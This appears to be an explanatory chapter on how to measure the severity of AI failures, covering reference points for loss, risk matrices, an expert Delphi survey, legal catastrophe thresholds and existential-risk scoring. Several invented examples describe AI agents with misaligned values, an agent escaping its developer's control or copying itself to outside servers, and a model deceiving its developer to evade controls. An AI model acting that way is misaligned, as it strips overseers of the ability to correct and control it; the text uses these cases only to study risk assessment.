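A loss function needs a zero point, a result that counts as no loss. To see why this matters, suppose the company runs file agents at two sites and records what each server earns overnight. Without an agent, each server earns $200, and the worst possible agent would lose $40,000. At site A, the best possible agent would raise earnings to $300, and the actual agent raises them to $210. At site B, the best possible agent would raise earnings to $210, and the actual agent reduces them to $120.

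| Measure | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative utility | −$210 | −$120 |
| Regret, the shortfall from the best case | $90 | $90 |
| Distance above the worst case (higher is better) | $40,210 | $40,120 |
| Loss against non-deployment | −$10 | $80 |

Regret is $90 at both sites, even though the agent at site A does some good and the agent at site B does damage. Regret combines the benefits an agent failed to deliver with the losses it caused, and separating them requires knowing what would have happened with no agent. Negative utility makes both agents look beneficial. Both are almost the same distance above the worst case because the worst case is so far away.

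At any one site, the choice of zero point does not affect which policy has the lower average loss, because moving it changes every policy's loss by the same amount. The choice matters when someone sets a limit, assigns zero severity to every result better than zero, or pools results from several sites.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theoretical work on misaligned AI often measures performance against the best case. Some of this work uses *normalized regret*, the shortfall from the best case divided by the gap between the best and worst cases. Normalized regret is about 0.002 at both sites, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

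Marklund and colleagues also reject the worst case as a reference, because it describes a capable agent that wants to do harm. People who worry about misalignment usually have in mind an agent that pursues some other goal and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. The paper compares this to people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to hurt the animals. The result is terrible for the animals, but arguably much better than deliberate torture.

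Another common zero point is the score of an agent that acts at random. In many environments, random actions barely change anything, so this score is close to the value of not deploying an agent. In others, random actions could ruin everything. The zero point would therefore mean different things in different environments.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values instead. They imagine a designer deciding whether to deploy an agent in an environment that people have already been improving. A reward function represents the designer's preferences by assigning a number to each state. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

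The *baseline value*, V∅, is the expected return if the designer does not deploy the agent. Anything lower is detrimental, but few people would call it a catastrophe if a robot brought the value below the baseline by knocking over a vase. The definition therefore needs a second reference value to show how large a drop is.

The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected return of a random trajectory that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, the trajectory is independent of the reward function and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. For example, the world might be in a completely random state at every step, or permanently blank.

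Such a trajectory lacks the connection to human preferences that the real world has. People have shaped the world to suit themselves and continue to do so, and they evolved to want some of what was already there, such as oxygen. The drop from the baseline to the orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of these benefits. Marklund and colleagues use it as a scale. An expected return V is *η-catastrophic*, for some η between 0 and 1, if

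V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

An outcome is unacceptable if V lies at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline to the orthogonal value. With η = 0, any value at or below the baseline is unacceptable, and with η = 1, only values at or below the orthogonal value are. The scale makes sense only if the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, though they acknowledge contrived exceptions in which human activity makes things worse.

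The expectations average over everything the designer is unsure about, including their own preferences, which they could in principle write out as a program but haven't yet. V also averages over the agents the design process might produce, so it describes the process rather than one finished agent.

Marklund and colleagues calculate both reference values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares whose edges wrap around. People most want the state to be at one randomly chosen square and least want it at another. The reward is close to 1 near the wanted square, close to −1 near the unwanted one, and close to 0 far from both. Past human activity has left the state fairly near the wanted square. Without an agent, the state moves one square closer to it at each step with probability 0.8. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

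The orthogonal value is exactly zero, because a trajectory independent of people's preferences is as likely to be near the unwanted square as the wanted one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the favourable starting state and 3.7 from later improvement. A value is therefore catastrophic if it is at most 3.9 when η = 0.5, or at most 5.85 when η = 0.25.

In these figures, blocked progress also counts in the same way as destruction. An agent that froze the grid in its starting state would keep the 4.1 but lose the 3.7, or 47 per cent of the whole drop, without destroying anything. This seems reasonable if the agent blocks progress permanently. But a reader told that the agent had gone almost halfway to catastrophe would probably assume it had destroyed something.

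### Minecraft and the choice of programming language

Marklund and colleagues concede that people might not regard any path through the grid as a catastrophe. To argue that the drop should count as one, they use an example from Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block.

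A uniform distribution over all such worlds takes only 12 symbols to describe in Python, not counting the code that every program of this sort shares. A random world from this distribution is almost certain to be a jumble of blocks with no sophisticated buildings or beautiful parks. Another distribution of 12 symbols or fewer is very unlikely to produce something the player values, or something the player detests, such as a city of giant spiders for a player with a phobia of them, because either would take a long description. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but far above the worst case.

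This argument is informal and depends on the programming language. Somebody could construct a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest description of any state, and the orthogonal trajectory might then consist of that city. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect the argument to hold in all common ones. They leave open whether simple states are rarely desirable for a fundamental reason. The gridworld avoids this problem because every trajectory there that is independent of people's preferences has an expected return of zero.

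The definition is also hard to apply to a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given task. In practice, the analyst would have to choose a simple state by hand. For the file agent, this might be a company whose disks are all blank. If blank disks would cost the company $50 million, a loss of $40,000 is only 0.08 per cent of that amount. The scale is therefore better suited to outcomes that undo much of what people have built than to ordinary accidents.

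### Scoring single trajectories

The definition applies to expected returns, so a policy with a high average return can pass despite rare disasters. With the same reference values as in the gridworld, a policy that returns 10 with probability 99 per cent and 0 otherwise has an average return of 9.9. This is above the baseline of 7.8, so the policy passes for every η, even though about one run in a hundred returns only the orthogonal value of 0.

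Marklund and colleagues don't offer a version for single trajectories, but their scale is easy to adapt. If R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, its score could be

η(τ) = max{0, (V∅ − R(τ)) / (V∅ − V⊥)}

A return of 10 scores 0, a return of 3.9 scores 0.5, and a return of 0 scores 1. If the analyst declares scores of 0.5 or more unacceptable, the policy has a violation probability of 1 per cent and an expected severity of 0.01. A policy that always returns 3.9 has a violation probability of 100 per cent and an expected severity of 0.5.

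The baseline in this adaptation is an average, and some trajectories would go badly even without an agent. In the gridworld, the unwanted square is occasionally next to the wanted one, and returns are then low whatever anyone does. A policy's violation probability therefore means little unless the analyst also reports the probability without deployment.

### Catastrophes that alignment tests allow

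Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) also use the term "η-catastrophic" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, but their η is a level of human value, whereas Marklund's is a fraction of a drop. A smaller η is therefore worse in their paper, the opposite of Marklund's.

In Cross and colleagues' model, a human value function f assigns a number to each state of the world, and training gives the agent its own value function g. The developers can test whether g is similar enough to f, and they deploy the agent if g passes. The agent then optimizes the world for g with increasing power. They call g η-catastrophic if this eventually brings the expected human value down to η or below, whatever the starting conditions and the method of optimization. They call g "catastrophic" if human value falls to its lowest possible level.

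One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases in which only one train turns, and 0 to both turning, because the trains then crash. The agent agrees with people on the first three outcomes but assigns 1.0 to the crash, so it steers towards the crash.

This agent can pass any test that allows it to disagree with people about at least a quarter of the states. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds with finitely many states. If people don't give any state the perfect value of 1, the test has to require exact agreement on every state to exclude all catastrophic value functions. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million states, so allowing even one disagreement per million states would be too lenient. The test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect,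 because a catastrophic value function then has to disagree with them about all of those states and at least one more.

In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues construct a catastrophic value function by essentially copying f and adding a very thin spike at its lowest point. A third result covers agents that care about everything people care about but make different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent might value the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

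These results prove that catastrophic value functions exist, but none gives the probability that training will produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spike unnatural. Calculating that probability would require a distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues consider one that favours simple functions, but its probabilities would depend on the choice of computing machine, much as the orthogonal value depends on the programming language.

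The results also assume unlimited optimizing power. One of their examples, the *Boltzmann optimizer*, allows a calculation for limited power. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by e to the power of k times the state's value, where k is the optimizing power, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all four states of the junction start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is:

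| Optimizing power k | Agent with the correct values | Agent that values the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 14% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 70% |

If evaluators think there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent values the crash, the violation probability at k = 10 is about 0.7 per cent. Evaluators would have to estimate that 1 per cent from evidence about training, because the theorems don't provide it.

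### Harm compared with what would have happened

Marklund and colleagues measure loss against non-deployment as a difference between two averages, which can hide harm to particular people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

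| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment but would have lived without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments have the same survival rate, but doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues explain this by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient under a *default action*, here no treatment. Harm is the amount by which the default would have been better, or zero if it would have been no better. Benefit is the amount by which the default would have been worse, or zero if it would have been no worse. The difference in average utility between an action and the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. This is 0.3 for both treatments, so an evaluator cannot tell from it that treatment 2 kills people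 who would have lived untreated.

Richens and colleagues then subtract an extra penalty for harm, scaled by a weight λ that expresses how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid harm. They tested this on a model of the drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent.

The same distinction affects AI agents in risky environments. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, multiply her investment by anything from 0 to 20, or cancel the investment. If the assistant's objective penalizes the variance of the return, the assistant never makes the clever trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. The objective penalizes the assistant for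 variance that comes mostly from the market. A violation probability has a similar flaw, because a run counts as a violation even if the market alone pushes Alice's return below the line.

Measuring harm in this sense requires knowing what would have happened to the same person without the agent. Statistics about outcomes cannot show this, but a simulation can, at least within its own assumptions, because the analyst can run the same world twice with the same random draws, once with the agent and once without it. Duffey already recommends using identical random draws to compare two policies.

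The choice of default can reverse the verdict. If hospitals already use treatment 1 routinely, it may be a more natural default than no treatment. Assuming that the two treatments work independently of each other, the expected harms are:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A doctor who wants to minimize harm and has only treatment 2 available would withhold it under the first default and give it under the second. Beckers and colleagues consider no treatment a bad default, because under it a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They instead use a *default utility*, which comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). An action then causes harm only if it causes an outcome worse than the default utility and an alternative would have led to a better one. If the default utility is that of a cured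 patient, treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, because treatment 2 would have saved them, while treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is intractable for all but simple causal models.

The default utility is also a choice. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication, which keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which has a 10 per cent risk of death (0) and otherwise leads to full health (1). If full health is the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery. But a patient who is used to the medication might regard 0.5 as the default. The expected harm is then zero for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so medication becomes the less harmful option.

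Non-deployment is also a default, so the objection about the doctor who treats nobody applies to it. A hospital that turns down an agent that would have saved patients has no loss measured against non-deployment, although its regret may be large. For the file agent, the company has to decide whether non-deployment means that staff clear the old files by hand or that nobody clears them. If staff would destroy a customer's records one night in 500, the agent halves that rate by doing so one night in 1,000. If nobody would clear the files, the agent causes all of those losses.

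## Severity in deaths, money, grades and lost futures

The file agent's losses were in dollars, so the company could average them. Assessors of advanced AI rarely have such figures, so they often grade outcomes instead, for example from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. They may then be tempted to add and multiply the grades.

Whether calculations with severity scores mean anything depends on the type of scale, as the psychologist S. S. Stevens explained in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An *ordinal* scale only puts outcomes in order, so an assessor could renumber five grades as 1, 2, 10, 11 and 500 without losing any information. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so comparing averages makes sense. A *ratio* scale, such as deaths or dollars, also has a true zero, so one outcome can be twice as bad as another.

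Expected severity requires a ratio scale, because every acceptable outcome has a severity of exactly zero. Suppose one policy has a 10 per cent chance of a grade 1 violation, and another a 4 per cent chance of a grade 3 violation. Their expected severities are 0.10 and 0.12, so the first policy looks safer. If the assessor had numbered the grades from 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, the figures would be 0.20 and 0.16, and the second would look safer.

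The distances between grades can matter even more. Suppose policy X has a 90 per cent chance of a grade 1 outcome and a 10 per cent chance of a grade 5 outcome, while policy Y always leads to grade 2.

| Harm assigned to grades 1 to 5 | Average for X | Average for Y | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grade number: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.4 | 2 | X |
| Twice as much each time: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2.5 | 2 | Y |
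| 100 times as much each time, starting at 1 | about 10 million | 100 | Y |

The order of the grades alone doesn't show which policy is safer, because X is much less likely to reach grade 2 or worse, but only X can reach grade 3 or worse. The order is enough only if one policy is at least as likely as the other to reach each grade or a worse one. These limits also apply when an AI model assigns the grades, as in some automated evaluations.

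### Risk matrices

Many organizations combine grades of probability and severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines how well these ratings match the product of probability and severity.

A single cell of a risk matrix can contain very different risks. Suppose a matrix has one row for all probabilities below 1 per cent and one column for all losses above $10,000. The file agent's 0.1 per cent chance of losing $40,000 falls in the same cell as a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $40 million, although the expected losses are $40 and $360,000. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than a tenth.

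A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a hazard is rated low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above 0.5. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75, so that worse hazards are rarer. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is then medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. A hazard with 0.375 for both is low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so setting priorities by the ratings would be worse than setting them at random. Many AI agents probably have a similar pattern of hazards, with frequent small mistakes and rare disasters.

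Risk matrices take little effort to make, and making one forces a team to discuss what could go wrong. Cox recommends using them cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. A team that knows the range of probabilities and losses a cell covers can also multiply them to get a range for the expected loss. For example, a probability of 0.1 to 1 per cent and a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 give an expected loss of $10 to $1,000, which is a wide range but more informative than "medium".

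### How 272 experts graded the risks of AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected severity grades from 272 experts in 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organizations continue as they are, and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

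The grades cover ten areas of harm. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes each grade in each area, including these three:

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
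| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If nothing changes, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. These five risks had the highest mean severity:

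| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

With pragmatic efforts, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. All 24 stayed at 5 per cent or more. The figure for misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, but it covers only part of the risk from misaligned systems, because the study's definition of dangerous capabilities also includes mass harm that such systems cause. The 24 figures can't be added up, because the categories overlap and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

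Taking the mean of the severity grades assumes that the steps between them are equal, but they are unequal in the study's descriptions. The minimum financial loss rises a hundredfold from grade 2 to grade 3 and again from grade 3 to grade 4, then a thousandfold to grade 5. The minimum number of deaths rises differently, from 1 in grade 3 to about 100 in grade 4 and 1 million in grade 5.

A risk with a 51 per cent chance of grade 3, a 49 per cent chance of grade 4 and no chance of catastrophe would have a mean of 3.49, the same as dangerous capabilities. If grade 1 counts as 1 and each grade is 100 times worse than the last, that risk has an expected harm of about 500,000, while dangerous capabilities have an expected harm of at least 21.5 million. On the same assumption, dangerous capabilities have about 1.7 times the expected harm of false information, although their means differ by only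 0.05.

The mean also makes the effect of the pragmatic efforts look small, because it fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points for each risk. But for competitive dynamics, the chance of catastrophe fell from 16.6 to about 7 per cent, so the expected harm would fall by more than half if catastrophes account for most of it. The means can show roughly where on the scale the experts placed a risk and whether they moved it up or down, but not whether one risk is twice as severe as another or how much harm a measure would prevent.

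The chance of catastrophe avoids this problem because it is a violation probability, with grade 5 as the unacceptable set. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive page with the results, lets readers rank the risks by this figure or by mean severity. The 21.5 per cent is the average probability of catastrophe that the experts gave, although the page describes the figure as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic".

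However, grade 5 covers a very wide range. A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, falls in the same grade as extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions within a grade may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. They also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion has no grade.

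Some forecasting tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The stricter definition probably explains part of the difference from Saeri's panel. The panel's makeup may also explain some of it. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The panel members disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which matters most if each grade of severity is many times worse than the last.

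MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, states that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". That may be right for a million deaths but is much less obvious for a loss of $100 billion, and the experts didn't report which of the two they had in mind. The underlying paper describes 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks and warns that small changes to the descriptions could move some risks across it.

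### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers and companies have set their own thresholds for catastrophic or severe harm. California enacted SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold as SB 53. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. OpenAI's current definition of severe harm dates from April 2025 and appears in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to those risks.

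| Source | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident involving listed conduct |
| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident involving listed conduct |
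| Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None in the definition |

In every case, reaching either the number of people or the sum of money is enough. The two laws list three kinds of conduct by a model: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of its developer or user. Neither law counts a fall in the value of company shares as damage.

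The same event can therefore be catastrophic by one definition and not by another. The last column of this table uses the Delphi study's scale for comparison.

| Invented event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Preparedness Framework | Delphi grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that has escaped its developer's control releases gas at a chemical plant and kills 60 people | Over the line | Under the line | 3 |
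| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack destroys property worth $5 billion | Over | Under | 4 |
| A chatbot's wrong medical advice kills 3,000 users over two years | Outside, because there is no single incident and no listed conduct | Over | 4 |
| Supervised trading agents cause a crash that wipes $300 billion off share prices | Outside, because the loss is in share values | Over, if lost share value counts as economic damage | 5 |

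The laws cover the escaped agent, which has the lowest Delphi grade of the four, but not the stock market crash, which has the highest. An evaluator who reports a 1 per cent "probability of catastrophe" therefore has to say whose definition of catastrophe they are using.

These thresholds also change. In an earlier draft of SB 53, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, the threshold was more than 100 people. If one run in a hundred of some agent kills 75 people in a way the law covers, the agent's violation probability is zero under the draft and 1 per cent under the final law. OpenAI's definition has changed too. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to severe harm to or the death of "many individuals" and included existential risk. The current definition refers to thousands of people and doesn't mention existential risk, though extinction would qualify.

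OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also address smaller harms. A high bar suits that purpose, while the lower bar in the two laws makes more sense for deciding what developers must assess and report to the public. Neither is a full severity scale, because an event that kills 51 people and one that kills 51 million both exceed the laws' threshold.

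### Putting deaths, injuries and money on one scale

To combine several kinds of harm into one expected severity, an analyst needs exchange rates between them. Governments have long used such rates to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. Many use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Economists estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* set the value at $13.2 million for 2023. At that value, 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

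The department values injuries as fractions of a death. A serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, or about $1.4 million. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 serious injuries exceed its threshold and 50 deaths do not, even though the department would value those injuries at only about five deaths.

The thresholds for people and money can also be compared by dividing one by the other:

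| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Preparedness Framework, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Delphi study, grade 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

An analyst who gives every violation the same severity is in effect using these ratios as prices for a life, although nobody proposed them for that purpose and a legislature may have separate reasons for each threshold. At $13.2 million per death, a million deaths would be equivalent to $13.2 trillion, 132 times the Delphi study's financial threshold. The 60 deaths at the chemical plant would be equivalent to $792 million, which is below SB 53's financial threshold even though 60 deaths is above its death threshold.

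There are good objections to the value of a statistical life. It describes small risks, so it is a weak guide to disasters that kill most of the people exposed to them. A person who would accept $1,320 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying would probably not accept $13.2 million for certain death. The value also depends on income, because poorer people can't afford to pay as much for safety. A single national figure avoids valuing some citizens more than others, but the problem returns when an AI system operates across countries with different figures. Finally, workers in dangerous jobs have at least some choice and receive extra pay, whereas people harmed by somebody else's agent may have neither.

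Another objection is to adding up small losses. If an agent's mistakes cost each of 8 billion people $10, the total is $80 billion, which equals about 6,000 deaths valued at $13.2 million each. Many people would consider the deaths far worse and would reject any exchange rate that makes the two equal.

An analyst can report deaths, injuries and money separately instead of setting an exchange rate between them. This gives readers more information, and it works well when one policy is better in every respect. When no policy is, somebody still has to choose. A company that refuses to spend an extra $30 million on a policy that would prevent one expected death has implicitly valued preventing that death at less than $30 million.

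The severity of losing control is harder to measure because it may do no damage at first. Suppose an agent copies itself to servers outside the company, and nothing else happens before the end of the trajectory. The loss in deaths or dollars is zero. Evaluators can instead score the escape by the later harm they expect from it. If they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the escaped agent eventually kills 10,000 people, the severity is 100 expected deaths. To avoid counting those deaths twice, they then have to leave them out of the rest of the calculation.

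The alternative is to treat loss of control as unacceptable in itself. SB 53's reporting rules do something like this. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls outside a test, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has to report it even if nobody has been hurt. But the law counts evading control as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

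### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

Human extinction and disempowerment are especially difficult to score. In disempowerment, people survive but permanently lose control over their future, perhaps to AI systems or to a small group that commands those systems. Counting only deaths among people alive today gives about 8.2 billion for extinction and possibly zero for disempowerment.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that the main loss in an existential catastrophe is the future. His definition of *existential risk* covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. He conservatively assumed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lived about 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, over a million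 times the number of people alive today. He also gave far larger estimates for futures with space settlements and minds that run on computers. If the number of future lives has no upper limit, the expected loss may not be finite.

Measuring severity in future lives instead of present deaths can completely reverse how policies rank. Suppose there are three policies, and disempowerment would destroy 90 per cent of the future's value. The table leaves out the descendants that victims of the ordinary accident would have had.

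| Policy | What can go wrong | Expected present deaths | Expected loss with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people | 10 | 10 |
| B | A 1-in-a-billion chance of extinction | 8.2 | 10 million |
| C | A 1-in-a-million chance of permanent disempowerment without deaths | 0 | 9 billion |

C is the safest policy and A the most dangerous if only present deaths count, but counting future lives makes C the most dangerous and A the safest by a factor of a million. Better probability estimates would hardly help, because B would be safer than A only if the chance of extinction under B were below 1 in 10¹⁵, and no test could establish a figure that low.

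Some philosophers reject the larger count because they think nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. On this view, B's figure goes back to 8.2 deaths. C's still shouldn't be zero, because people alive today would lose control over the rest of their lives.

A more modest objection is that future lives matter but there probably won't be so many of them. If other dangers give humanity a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, it can expect to survive only about another 100 years. At today's population, this is roughly 10 billion lifetimes instead of 10¹⁶. Policy B then has an expected loss of about 10, the same as A, while C's is still about 9,000. A *discount rate* of 1 per cent a year, which makes each year's lives count 1 per cent less than the previous year's, has much the same effect. The severity of extinction therefore depends partly on how safe the world would otherwise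 be.

Giving the two views different weights doesn't solve the problem, because the view with the larger numbers determines the result even if the analyst thinks it is almost certainly wrong. An analyst who weights Bostrom's count at 1 per cent and present deaths at 99 per cent still gets an expected loss of about 100,000 for policy B. The same problem of common units came up with the company and its customers, but here one unit is more than a million times as large as the other.

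Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition that uses proportions. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. Written as a severity score, the share lost is

severity = (V_before − V_after) / V_before

where V_before is the future's expected value just before the event and V_after is its expected value just afterwards. If a permanent dictatorship leaves a tenth of the expected value, its severity is 0.9. Under Bostrom's definition, a dictatorship counts as a catastrophe only if the loss is permanent, so people may have to wait centuries to find out. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, a dictatorship with a small chance of eventual recovery can count as soon as it takes power.

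A share has the advantage that extinction scores 1 whether the future would have held 10 billion lives or 10¹⁶, provided extinction has a value of zero. A future of endless suffering could be worse than extinction and so score above 1. Marklund and colleagues' scale is similar, but it starts from the baseline value and doesn't use extinction as its reference point.

The size of the future matters again when comparing extinction with ordinary harm. An accident that kills 10,000 people destroys about a trillionth of the value if the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, but about a millionth if it holds 10 billion. The result also depends on what counts as one event. Three successive events that each destroy 40 per cent of the remaining value together destroy 78 per cent of the original value, though none destroys most of what remained before it. This matters for disempowerment, which might happen gradually.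 Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their work and consent, and that this power may weaken as AI replaces them. Measuring such a gradual change requires a long horizon, perhaps several decades.

Bostrom suggested, as a rule of thumb, that decisions made for the good of humanity as a whole should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. This turns the problem back into a violation probability, so nobody has to estimate how many lives the future might hold. Policy A is the safest under this rule because its accident cannot cause extinction. But A would still rank above B if its accident were certain to kill a million people, as long as humanity's long-term survival was unaffected. An institution that finds this unacceptable could set one limit on the probability of existential catastrophe and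 another on expected deaths from everything else. It would then have to decide how small a chance of extinction it is willing to accept.

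## Combining probability and severity in one measure

A line and a severity scale still leave an outcome profile with many probabilities and many losses. A risk functional turns the profile into one number, and two functionals can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Three policies, each with only one way to go wrong, are enough to show this:

- The *small-loss policy* has a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 10.
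- The *medium-loss policy* has a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 100.
- The *large-loss policy* has a 0.1 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000.

Each of these losses counts as a violation, and the severity is otherwise zero. Severity could be measured in any unit on a ratio scale, such as thousands of dollars.

Six functionals are in common use. In the definitions below, S is the severity of a trajectory and α is a small fraction such as 5 per cent.

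| Functional | Definition |
|---|---|
| Violation probability | The probability that S is above zero |
| Expected severity | The average of S over all trajectories, E[S] |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The smallest number that S exceeds with a probability of at most α |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | The average of S over the worst fraction α of trajectories |
| Entropic measure | (1/γ) ln E[exp(γS)], where the coefficient γ is a positive number |
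| Worst case | The largest value that S can take |

Most of these measures come from insurance and finance. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, trace an early form of expected severity to K. F. W. Hattendorff, who introduced it in 1868. They describe VaR as the industry standard in finance despite its serious faults. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, tail value at risk and average value at risk.

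| Functional | Small-loss | Medium-loss | Large-loss | Riskiest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | Small-loss |
| Expected severity | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
| VaR at 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 | Small-loss |
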